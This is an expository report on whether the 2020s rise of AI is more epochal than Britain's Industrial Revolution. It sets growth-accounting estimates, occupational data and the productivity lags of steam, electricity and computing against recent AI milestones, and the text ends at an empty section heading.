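# Are the 2020s a more epochal period than the Industrial Revolution?

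## What is being compared, and what would make a decade epochal?

The Industrial Revolution was the mechanisation of British industry between about 1760 and 1840, and the changes in work, towns and incomes that came with it. Economic historians usually rank it with the adoption of agriculture as one of the two great turning points in material life. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) now use it as a yardstick. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it is still unclear what "comparable" would mean. This vagueness leads people to argue past each other when one is thinking of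 British incomes in 1900 and another of a weaver's wages in 1830.

### Britain, about 1760 to 1840

In 1760 spinning was cottage work, and most people lived in the countryside. London had about 675,000 inhabitants at mid-century, and the next largest town, Edinburgh, had 57,000. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person spin several threads at once by hand. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a spinning machine that was driven by a water wheel and so needed a mill. James Watt patented the separate condenser the same year, a chamber that let a steam engine do the same work on much less coal. Arkwright opened a mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, and for some years factories clustered along fast rivers. In the 1780s better engines from Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton began to let owners build in towns instead. Manchester and neighbouring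 Salford had more than fifty cotton mills by 1802.

Weaving changed much later. Cheap machine-spun yarn raised the number of hand weavers to nearly a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820, and the power loom that Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785 took decades to become a serious rival. According to an 1823 text in the Modern History Sourcebook, Manchester and its surroundings had about 2,000 power looms in fourteen factories in 1818 and 5,732 in thirty-two factories in 1821. The same text puts the number in all of Great Britain in 1823 at 10,000 or more. This growth was fast, but it started from a tiny base and came half a century after the water frame.

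The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first steam line between two large towns, followed in 1830. About a third of the people of England and Wales lived in towns in 1801, when Manchester was already the largest town after London. According to Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on the history of population, more than half of Britain's people lived in towns by 1851, a first for any society.

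### AI, 2020 to December 2026

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) that could pick up a new task from a few examples. Late that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as well as laboratory experiments could. Most people outside the field first encountered language models in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024. During 2025 the leading companies turned such models into agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

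In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the next day.

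The two chronologies list different kinds of things. The British one includes inventions, but also looms in use and people living in towns. The AI one consists almost entirely of new machine capabilities, so its entries correspond to Arkwright's patent rather than to the growth of Manchester.

### The measures

GDP per head is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population and corrected for inflation. It is a crude measure of how well people live, but the economist Basil Halperin shows in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* that people in countries with a higher GDP per head live longer, lose fewer babies and report more satisfaction with their lives. He warns that these are only correlations.

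Small differences in growth rates have large effects over time because growth compounds. Something that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 0.1% a year, income takes about 700 years to double and rises by 5% over a working life of fifty years, which hardly anyone would notice. At 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years. The economist Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts Britain's growth at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02% by 1850, so the doubling time fell from nearly a thousand years to 68. Halperin gives rounder figures that rise more slowly, with growth of 0.1% a year from around 1750 and 1% only from around 1870. Some economists think AI could bring about explosive growth, in which world output would grow by more than 30% a year and double in under three years.

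Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the contributions of labour, capital (machines, buildings), land and whatever remains. In the basic version that Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, set out, land drops away and output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of the inputs do not explain. In growth rates this becomes: growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP. Suppose output per worker grows by 1% a year and capital per worker by 1.5%. Extra capital then accounts for half a percentage point, and TFP for the other half.

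Economists read TFP as a rough gauge of technical progress. It is rough because A is a remainder, so it includes anything mismeasured or left out. Growth that came from uncounted new farmland, for instance, can be mistaken for the result of invention. Crafts and Woltjer also point out that any revision to output growth changes TFP growth by the same amount, so when historians lowered their estimates of output growth in early industrial Britain, their estimates of TFP growth fell too.

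A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which only makes bakers more productive. Electricity and computing are the other standard examples, and Kishtainy thinks AI probably belongs with them.

The remaining terms concern workers:

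- The real wage is pay corrected for changes in prices. If a weaver's pay goes from 10 shillings a week to 12 while the price of food, rent and fuel rises by a quarter, the real wage has fallen by 4%, because 1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96.
- The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, 1 − α in the equation above.
- Engels' pause is the economic historian Robert Allen's name for the early decades of industrialisation, when output per worker rose and real wages hardly did. Friedrich Engels had described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.
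- Technological unemployment is work lost to a new technology and not made good by new work. As Kishtainy notes, it could not exist if a new job appeared at once for every worker who lost one to a machine.
- Occupational churn is how much the mix of jobs in an economy changes over a given period. It can be high with nobody out of work, and low while many people are.
- Dislocation is the loss of livelihood, home or customary way of life faster than people can replace it.

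### Five tests of an epochal period

"Epochal" has no agreed definition. It seems best to break it into five questions and to ask them of both periods.

1. Size: how large does the change prove to be in the end, in income but also in health, length of life and the range of activities it reaches?
2. Speed: how much of it happens in a year or a decade?
3. Trend: does it break a pattern that had held for generations?
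4. Dislocation: how many people lose their livelihood or way of life faster than they can replace it, and for how long?
5. Reversibility: could anyone undo the change afterwards, or would it fade by itself?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put irreversibility at the centre. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no group would have the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. They then ask how broad and how extreme the change is, both of which this report counts under size. They do not make dislocation a criterion, which is reasonable for classifying technologies but leaves out most of what made contemporaries angry.

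A development can easily pass one test and fail another. Electricity does very well on size and reversibility: Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think an attempt to eliminate it now would very likely lead to catastrophic loss of life. It does badly on trend. American GDP per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web cause no visible break in Halperin's chart of that growth. But growth may have stayed steady only because inventions like electricity kept coming along, in which case electricity helped sustain the trend without changing it.

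The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Nuclear weapons have had a lasting effect on great-power war, but they left most of economic life unchanged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also cite the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which typists have never managed to replace but nobody would call epochal.

Some other periods also looked epochal until their growth stopped. Goldstone's *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002) describes spurts in medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, when population, living standards and technology all rose for a sustained time. A Dutch merchant in 1650 could reasonably have said that a new age had begun. On the usual view, the British case is different because the growth that began there continued.

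National income grew fairly slowly during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, finds a gradual acceleration and no "take-off". On Clancy's figures, Britain had settled into growth of 1% a year only by 1850. Even at that rate, income per head rises by about 10% in a decade, compared with 22% at the American rate of 2%. Speed of growth should not be the only criterion for an epochal decade, because by that measure an unremarkable decade in modern America would outrank any decade of the Industrial Revolution.

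Size, trend and reversibility affect how much a period matters in the long run, while dislocation affects how hard it is to live through. Speed affects both. A trade can shrink over forty years mostly because old workers retire and their children choose other work. If it shrinks by the same amount in five years, people lose their income mid-career. A historian who compared only the start and the end would miss this difference.

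### A finished period and an unfinished one

The Industrial Revolution lasted about eighty years and ended long ago, while the 2020s are less than seven years old. Seven years into the Industrial Revolution was 1767, before either of the great patents. Seven years after the patents was still only 1776, when Boulton and Watt's first engines were going into service. According to Crafts's research, as Kishtainy reports it, the productivity gains from steam came only after 1830. A small measured effect of AI by 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a large eventual effect. It isn't evidence for one either, since the effects of many technologies started small and stayed small.

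Historians also chose the first period in hindsight. They study Britain from 1760 to 1840 because of what came after, whereas the 2020s are simply the decade people are living in now. A fair comparison would set the 2020s against all the decades that seemed momentous at the time, including those of Goldstone's spurts.

This problem affects some tests more than others. We can partly judge speed and dislocation from existing figures, but we can't do the same for size and reversibility, so any score the 2020s get on those two rests partly on a forecast. Because nobody can be certain in advance how much change AI will bring, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions refer to AI with the "potential" for a given level of change.

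The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Against historic normalization*. He argues that uncertain people turn to history and find a story whose ending reassures them, so they underestimate how new their situation may be. His examples are fascism, the Cold War and the Manhattan Project, but the Industrial Revolution fits the pattern well, because we know that the weavers' great-grandchildren were better off. This is a good objection to using the precedent to predict that AI will turn out well, but a weaker one to using the Industrial Revolution as a measure of size or speed, because those comparisons do not depend on a happy ending.

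Other events also affect the figures. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and a bad harvest could raise bread prices and cut real wages regardless of mechanisation. War even changed the pace of mechanisation. Smith (2026), in *Labor shortages and industrial advancement*, reports research in which wartime labour shortages pushed English farmers to adopt labour-saving technology. Single years are a poor guide in such a series. Clancy finds that growth at ten times the long-run average was relatively common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution because the average was so close to zero. The pandemic causes a similar problem at the start of the 2020s. It cut British output by about a tenth in 2020, and most of that returned the following year, so a growth rate measured from 2020 includes a recovery that had nothing to do with AI. Starting from 2019 avoids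 most of this distortion.

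## How fast did Britain's economy change during the Industrial Revolution?

In the 1960s, the standard estimate of Britain's economic growth from 1800 to 1830 was 2.7% a year. The current estimate is about 1.6%, and much of that growth came from a rising population. Some historians conclude that there was barely a revolution, while others think growth rates are a poor way to identify one.

### Where the growth came from

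The basic growth accounting equation leaves out land, but farming was such a large part of the early industrial economy that it has to go back in:

growth of output = 0.35 × growth of capital + 0.50 × growth of labour + 0.15 × growth of land + growth of TFP

The weights are again shares of national income. This assumes competitive markets, in which employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker adds to output. If half of all income goes to labour, 1% more labour should raise output by about half a percent.

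For 1800 to 1830, Crafts and Woltjer put the growth of capital at 1.6% a year, labour at 1.3%, land at 0.1% and output at 1.6%. The contributions, in percentage points, are then:

- capital: 0.35 × 1.6 = 0.56
- labour: 0.50 × 1.3 = 0.65
- land: 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.02

Growth in inputs accounts for 1.23 percentage points of the 1.6% annual growth in output, which leaves total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.37% a year. After thirty years at that rate, the British were getting about 12% more output from the same inputs. Output per worker grew by only 0.3% a year, and at that rate it would take more than two centuries to double. The increase in the number of workers contributed the most to output growth.

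Growth was this slow mainly because the industries that used new machines, such as the water frame and the steam engine, were a small part of the economy. The many domestic servants, for example, worked much as they always had. Crafts and Woltjer report estimates that between 1780 and 1860 TFP grew by 1.2% a year in the modernised sectors and by 0.3% elsewhere. The modernised sectors produced 29% of output and 65% of the country's TFP growth, and cotton textiles alone contributed about a quarter of it.

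### Why the estimates fell

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first full set of national accounts for the period in 1962. Charles Feinstein later combined their output figures with his own estimates of the inputs. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the output figures downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s. The newest estimates follow a large reconstruction of British output that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. Crafts and Woltjer compare the three generations of estimates. Each cell below gives output growth, then TFP growth, both in % a year.

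| Estimate | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, with Deane and Cole's output | 1.1 / 0.32 | 2.7 / 1.45 | 2.5 / 1.01 |
| Crafts and Harley | 1.0 / 0.22 | 1.9 / 0.54 | 2.5 / 0.83 |
| Newest | 1.2 / 0.29 | 1.6 / 0.37 | 2.3 / 0.71 |

Nearly all of the revision is in the middle column. Between the first row and the last, estimated output growth falls by 1.1 percentage points, and TFP growth, which is calculated as the remainder, falls by almost exactly as much. The revisions also changed the timing of growth. In Feinstein's figures, TFP growth more than quadruples after 1800 and then slows, which fit W. W. Rostow's idea of a "take-off", a sudden shift to fast growth within a couple of decades. In the newest figures, TFP growth rises in each period and is highest after 1830, when the Industrial Revolution, as usually dated, was nearly over.

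*Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) traces the old, high figures to two mistakes. One was that Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial production gave cotton too much weight, partly because he assumed that industries without records had grown as fast as the average of those with records. That roughly doubled cotton's effective weight, from 6% of industry to 12%. If cotton grew by 7% a year and everything else by 1.5%, industry as a whole would grow by 1.8% with the smaller weight and by 2.2% with the larger one.

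The other mistake was in the price index. Deane and Cole divided money incomes by a price index to remove inflation, but their index was a poor match for the prices of what the whole economy produced. Such an error can be large. For example, if money income is flat over a decade in which prices fall by 10%, real output has grown by 11%, but using an index that falls by 20% would give growth of 25%.

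All these figures are uncertain. Feinstein said that he could estimate capital only by "reliance on conjecture and speculation". Antràs and Voth therefore looked for a check that did not use the output figures. Everything a country produces ends up as somebody's income, so if the country produces more from the same inputs, workers, landowners or owners of capital must be earning more per hour, per acre or per machine. TFP growth should therefore equal the growth of real wages, rents and returns to capital, each weighted by its share of income. For example, if wages grow by 0.3% a year, returns to capital by 0.2% and rents by 1%, the weights above give TFP growth of 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.37% a year.

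When Antràs and Voth did this with real series for 1770 to 1860, they also found slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. This makes it much less likely that the low estimates come from bad output data. It doesn't rule out a fault in the assumptions both methods share, such as competitive markets, because that would bias both estimates by the same amount.

### Growth before 1760

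All of these estimates start in 1760 or later, so they don't show how much of the growth was new. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) goes back to 1250. Most of that period has no good figures for output or capital, so the paper mainly uses real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the whole period.

The trouble with wages is plague. The Black Death of 1348 and later outbreaks halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose a great deal because fewer people were sharing the same land. Anyone who used wages as a measure of productivity would conclude that the plague had made the English better at farming. In its simplest form, the correction is

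W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. Here α measures how strongly wages fall as more people crowd onto the land. Bouscasse and colleagues first estimate it by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the Black Death swamped everything else that affected wages in those years. They get 0.70, so 10% more people means wages about 7% lower. It follows that if the population grows by 10% and wages stay where they are, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

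By 1630 both the population and the real wage were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. On this reasoning, productivity had not grown for more than three centuries. Then, during the 17th century, population and wages began rising together, which is very hard to explain unless productivity was rising too. The simple model estimates that productivity grew by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 19% a decade afterwards, an acceleration that looks like a revolution.

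The full model, which adds capital and allows land to become less important to production after 1760, estimates much slower productivity growth. Growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Before steam, most energy came from the land, as fodder for horses and food for labourers. Coal needed very little land. Bouscasse and colleagues infer the size of this change from rents. Labour and capital grew enormously after 1760, so rents should have risen sharply if land had stayed as important as before, but they rose only modestly.

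A rate of 5% a decade is about 0.5% a year, close to the 0.54% average for 1800 to 1860 in the newest growth-accounting estimates, which use a quite different method. But the drop from 19% to 5% partly reflects how the full model classifies growth. Replacing horses with coal-fired engines is a large part of what most people mean by the Industrial Revolution, and the full model attributes much of that change to the falling importance of land instead of to productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues call productivity growth "just a measure of our ignorance". It is the growth a model can't otherwise explain, so a model that explains more of the growth gives a lower estimate of productivity growth.

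The starting date of 1600 is also uncertain. In the simple version of the model, there is only a 60% probability that growth picked up before 1640, and a 73% probability that it did before 1680. The economist Gregory Clark estimates from wages, rents and returns to capital that English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their estimate seems more believable, since Robert Allen's separate estimates for farming show an even larger rise over the same period.

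### The case that averages hide a revolution

People at the time had no doubt that the changes were extraordinary. The magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1806 that the speed of progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility". Berg and Hudson (1992), in *Rehabilitating the industrial revolution*, argued that testimony like his was a better guide to the pace of change than the national accounts.

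Berg and Hudson's complaint was partly about measurement. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others. He had little direct evidence on services and assumed that they grew with the population before 1801. The occupational counts behind his weights could be wrong by as much as 60% for large groups such as industry and agriculture. Berg and Hudson thought that such gaps probably made growth look slower than it was. The newest estimate supports them a little for 1760 to 1800, when it is slightly higher than Crafts and Harley's, but it is lower than theirs for 1800 to 1830.

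They also argue that fast growth and an industrial revolution are different things. British wool output rose by 150% over the 18th century, which is a slow rate of under 1% a year. Over the same period, Yorkshire's share of that output rose from about 20% to about 60%. If national output started at 100 and rose to 250, Yorkshire's rose from 20 to 150, an increase of 650%, while the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100. The slow national rate is an average of an upheaval in Yorkshire and near-stagnation elsewhere.

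Berg and Hudson also doubted that anyone could sort the economy into a modern part and a traditional part. Cotton manufacturers ran steam-powered spinning mills but also employed many handloom weavers who worked at home. Artisan wool workers in West Yorkshire jointly built mills for some of the work and did the rest themselves. Peter Stubs of Warrington is hard to place in either sector, because he was an innkeeper, brewer and file maker who used the dregs from his beer barrels to strengthen the files.

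Some changes barely show up in output figures. Berg and Hudson think the role of women and children in manufacturing for the market probably peaked in these years. The original spinning jenny, for example, had a horizontal wheel that was most comfortable for children of nine to twelve. Fast technical change can even lower measured productivity for a while, because early machines break down, go out of date quickly and need workers who have yet to learn how to use them. Berg and Hudson point out that when Crafts applied his methods to seven European countries, only Britain and Hungary showed a long rise in the trend of industrial growth. Germany and Russia did not, yet nobody doubts that Germany industrialised, so a long rise in the trend isn't a good test for an industrial revolution.

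In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, the economist Peter Temin (1997) used trade patterns to test whether technical progress had reached many industries or only a few, and concluded that it was widespread. Suppose British workers earn 20% more than foreign ones but make hats 30% faster. British hats are cheaper, so Britain exports them. If cotton machinery then pushes British wages up to 50% above the foreign level while hat-making doesn't improve, foreign hats become cheaper and Britain should start to import them. So if progress had been confined to cotton and iron, Britain should have stopped exporting most other manufactures. But in the middle of the 19th century it was still exporting hats, soap, glass, books, beer and cutlery, and it imported mostly food and raw materials.

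Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a model of the whole economy and its trade. Britain's population was growing fast on limited farmland, so the country needed more and more imported food. Cotton and iron exports could not pay for all of it, because their prices fell as volumes rose. The older industries therefore had to keep exporting, whether or not they had improved. They could do so partly because foreign hats and cutlery were imperfect substitutes for British ones.

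Antràs and Voth thought the simulation had some puzzling implications of its own. Still, it shows that a country can export many kinds of goods when only a few of its industries are progressing, so Temin's test is weaker than it first appears. The importance of food imports in the reply also fits a later paper, *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014), which finds that trade mattered little to British living standards in the 1760s but a great deal by the 1850s.

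### Towns and occupations

The growth of towns looks far more revolutionary than the growth of output. The population roughly doubled between 1801 and 1851 while the urban share rose past a half, so the number of people living in towns about tripled. Output per worker rose by only about a third. London had already grown quickly, from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, but so much growth in provincial industrial towns was new.

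The evidence on occupations is more awkward for anyone who wants a revolution after 1760. In the familiar story, people left the farms and went into the factories. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, reports that the share of men in the "secondary sector" was already remarkably high in 1701. The term covers everyone who makes a physical product, whether a village blacksmith, a weaver at home or a mill hand. The Cambridge project that he directs has produced these figures for men in England and Wales:

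| Share of male workers | 1710 | 1817 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 50% | 36% | 19% |
| Secondary sector | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| Services | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| Mining | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The secondary sector's share of employment rose by only two percentage points between 1817 and 1871, during the heyday of the factory. Services and mining absorbed nearly all of the decline in agriculture's share over those years. Much of the earlier move into manufacturing happened in the 17th century, according to the University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'*, which announced a public database of more than 160 million records. Historians had missed this shift because the older estimates were poor. Shaw-Taylor's *The Occupational Structure of England c.1650-1871* puts the secondary sector at the start of the 18th century at perhaps twice the size that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had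 estimated.

A country can move people out of farming only if the remaining farmers can feed them. Campop finds that England and Wales fed their people in 1701 with 47% of the labour force in agriculture. In the 1690s, famine had killed around a tenth of the people of Scotland and France, but apparently no one in England. According to the Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, agriculture's share of the workforce then stopped falling between about 1730 and 1801. This pause included the first forty years of the Industrial Revolution.

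The evidence is much better for the 19th century than for the 17th. From 1841 the project uses the census, and for about 1817 it uses baptism registers, which recorded the father's occupation. Before 1801 it relies mainly on wills and probate inventories, which are heavily biased towards the better-off. Sebastian Keibek developed a method to correct for this bias, and the accuracy of the early figures depends on it. These tables also leave out women, many of whom spun yarn at home.

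These findings complicate both sides of the debate. Antràs and Voth summarised the gradualist view as being that the truly revolutionary change was the movement of labour from agriculture to industry, but much of that movement happened before 1760. However, the secondary sector's share of workers can stay flat while their hours, workplaces, tools and employers all change. A man who wove at home in 1710 and a man who minded machines in a mill in 1850 both count as secondary-sector workers. The changes after 1760 were mainly in how and where people made things, more than in what share of people made them.

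### The same growth rate as modern America

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the change was gradual. In *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026), he notes that Britain's real GDP grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest years, in the mid-1800s. The American economy grew almost as fast from 2000 to 2025, averaging 2.2% a year, and few people would call that period an industrial revolution.

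The arithmetic is correct, and 2.3% is also Crafts and Woltjer's figure for 1830 to 1860. But the British and American figures both measure total output, so they include population growth. Output per worker in Britain grew by about 1.1% a year in those decades. The American population grew by about 0.8% a year after 2000, so output per person grew by roughly 1.4% a year, slightly faster than in Britain at its peak.

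That does not make the two periods equally transformative, partly because the same growth rate can be normal for one country and unprecedented for another. American incomes had been growing at about 2% a year for generations, so the years after 2000 were, if anything, a little disappointing. Clancy puts the growth of British income per head after 1850 at about fifteen times its medieval rate.

Two economies with the same growth rate can also go through very different amounts of turmoil. Suppose every industry in one economy grows by 2% a year, while in another a fifth of the economy grows by 18% and the rest shrinks by 2%. Both grow by 2% overall (0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 2 = 2), but in the second, most people work in declining trades and many will have to move or retrain. Britain, with its cotton towns and Yorkshire wool, was closer to the second economy than you would guess from its national accounts.

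The difference in wealth has the opposite effect, because a rich country can add far more goods and services at the same growth rate. English GDP per head was about £2,300 in 1800, in 2013 prices, and is more than £30,000 today. Growth of 1% therefore added £23 per person a year then and adds over £300 now. But £23 meant a good deal more to a family that spent most of its income on food.

Finally, growth rates tend to understate the gains from new products. To compare output in two years, a statistician has to value it at common prices, but a railway ticket from Liverpool to Manchester had no price in 1760 because there was no railway. The price of a new product has often fallen a long way before the product enters the index, so the index misses the gain. Statisticians have the same problem with free chatbots. Both of Rinehart's figures are therefore probably too low, and it is hard to know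 which is further off.

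## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, but steam raised British productivity most between 1850 and 1870. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the lag at about 80 years. Electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, and computers took less time. Part of the delay came from engineering, and part came from the fact that a new technology starts out as a tiny share of the economy, so even very fast improvement in it barely raises overall productivity.

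### The ceiling on a young technology

To measure one technology, economists split the usual growth accounts further. A technology can raise labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) in two ways. Firms use more of the new equipment, and the industry that supplies it becomes more efficient. In percentage points a year:

contribution = s × growth of the equipment per worker + w × growth of TFP in the supplying industry

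where s is the share of national income that the equipment earns for its owners, and w is the supplying industry's sales divided by GDP.

Between 1800 and 1830, income from steam engines was about 0.4% of British income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives a first term of about 0.016 percentage points a year. If horsepower per worker had grown ten times as fast, the first term would have been only 0.16 points until the income share rose. In America from 1974 to 1990, computing and telecommunications equipment per worker grew by about 12% a year, only three times as fast as steam. But income from this equipment was 3.3% of the total, so the first term was 0.41 points.

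The second term is harder to find for steam, so Crafts works it out from costs. After correcting for inflation, a horsepower cost a textile mill about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Crafts and Woltjer bring together estimates of this kind for three technologies. The figures are percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

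| Technology and period | More equipment | TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, US, 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| The same, with spillovers | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, US, 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
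| Computing and telecoms, US, 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Computing and telecoms, US, 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Steam added 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1830, or about 1% in total. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

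A technology can make a very large contribution to productivity by historical standards while overall growth disappoints, as computing did. By 1987, computing and telecoms were already adding more than twice as much to annual productivity growth as steam did in either of its later periods. Yet that year the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth was poor because it was weak in the rest of the economy. From 1974 to 2012, TFP grew by only 0.79% a year, and the industries that produced the new equipment and software accounted for 54% of that.

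Steam raised productivity less in total than computing and telecoms did, even over a period more than twice as long. If you compound the figures in the table, steam raised British output per worker by about 28% between 1830 and 1910, while computing and telecoms raised American labour productivity by about 41% between 1974 and 2012.

### Why steam was slow

Steam began as an expensive source of power with a good rival in the water wheel. These are Crafts's figures for the horsepower in use in Britain and the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, in the money of the time:

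| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost per steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

The cost in the first row is for a mine engine of the type that preceded Watt's, and the costs in the later rows are for a textile mill near cheap coal. Watt's engine made steam much cheaper, but the cost then stayed the same for thirty years, and steam only became as cheap as water power in 1830.

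The main problem was how much coal the engines burned. The older engines burned about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. Getting down to 5 pounds took high-pressure steam, which needed much better boilers. Engineers in Cornwall built high-pressure engines for the tin mines early in the 19th century because coal was very expensive there. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the Cornish engine was not worth its extra cost to them. High pressure became economic in the mills only after the invention of a new boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high-pressure steam after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked.

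Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.41 points a year that Crafts attributes to steam in its best years, 1850 to 1870. Factory and mine engines supplied 0.12 and steamships 0.03. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable, but by the 1890s more efficient engines had made it profitable to steam from Britain to the Far East. Steamships then contributed more to growth than the railways, whose building boom was over.

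All this makes it hard to attribute the Industrial Revolution to the steam engine. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Steam accounted for perhaps a quarter of the growth in output per worker in the mid-19th century, and much less before that.

### Why electricity was slow

American factories switched to electricity faster than British ones had switched to steam. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, reports that electricity supplied 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and 80% in 1930. But the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

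In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Many early electric factories kept the shaft and belts and replaced the engine with a large electric motor. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes two later stages. Factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor, and then eventually scrapped the shafts and gave every machine a motor.

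The electric motor saved some energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, thinks its greater benefit was that factories could produce more with the same labour and capital. Once machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, managers could arrange them in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings and move materials more easily.

The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had so little visible effect in the 1980s. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes him blaming the delay with electricity on the old factories. These were designed around steam or water power and still worked, so replacing them early would have lost money, but companies building new plants could take full advantage of electricity at once.

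David also tried to measure the gains from redesign. He found that industries that added electric motors faster in the 1920s also had a larger acceleration in TFP growth. Counting this effect raises electricity's contribution in the 1920s from 0.14 to 0.37 points a year. The larger figure is less certain because it depends on the motors having caused the acceleration, and an industry that was reorganising for other reasons might also have bought a lot of motors.

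Damron has better evidence that the effect was real, because he uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The size of the effect on the whole economy is still uncertain. In 2002 Crafts estimated that electricity contributed 0.54 percentage points a year from 1899 to 1929, well above any later estimate in the table.

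### Whether the wait is getting shorter

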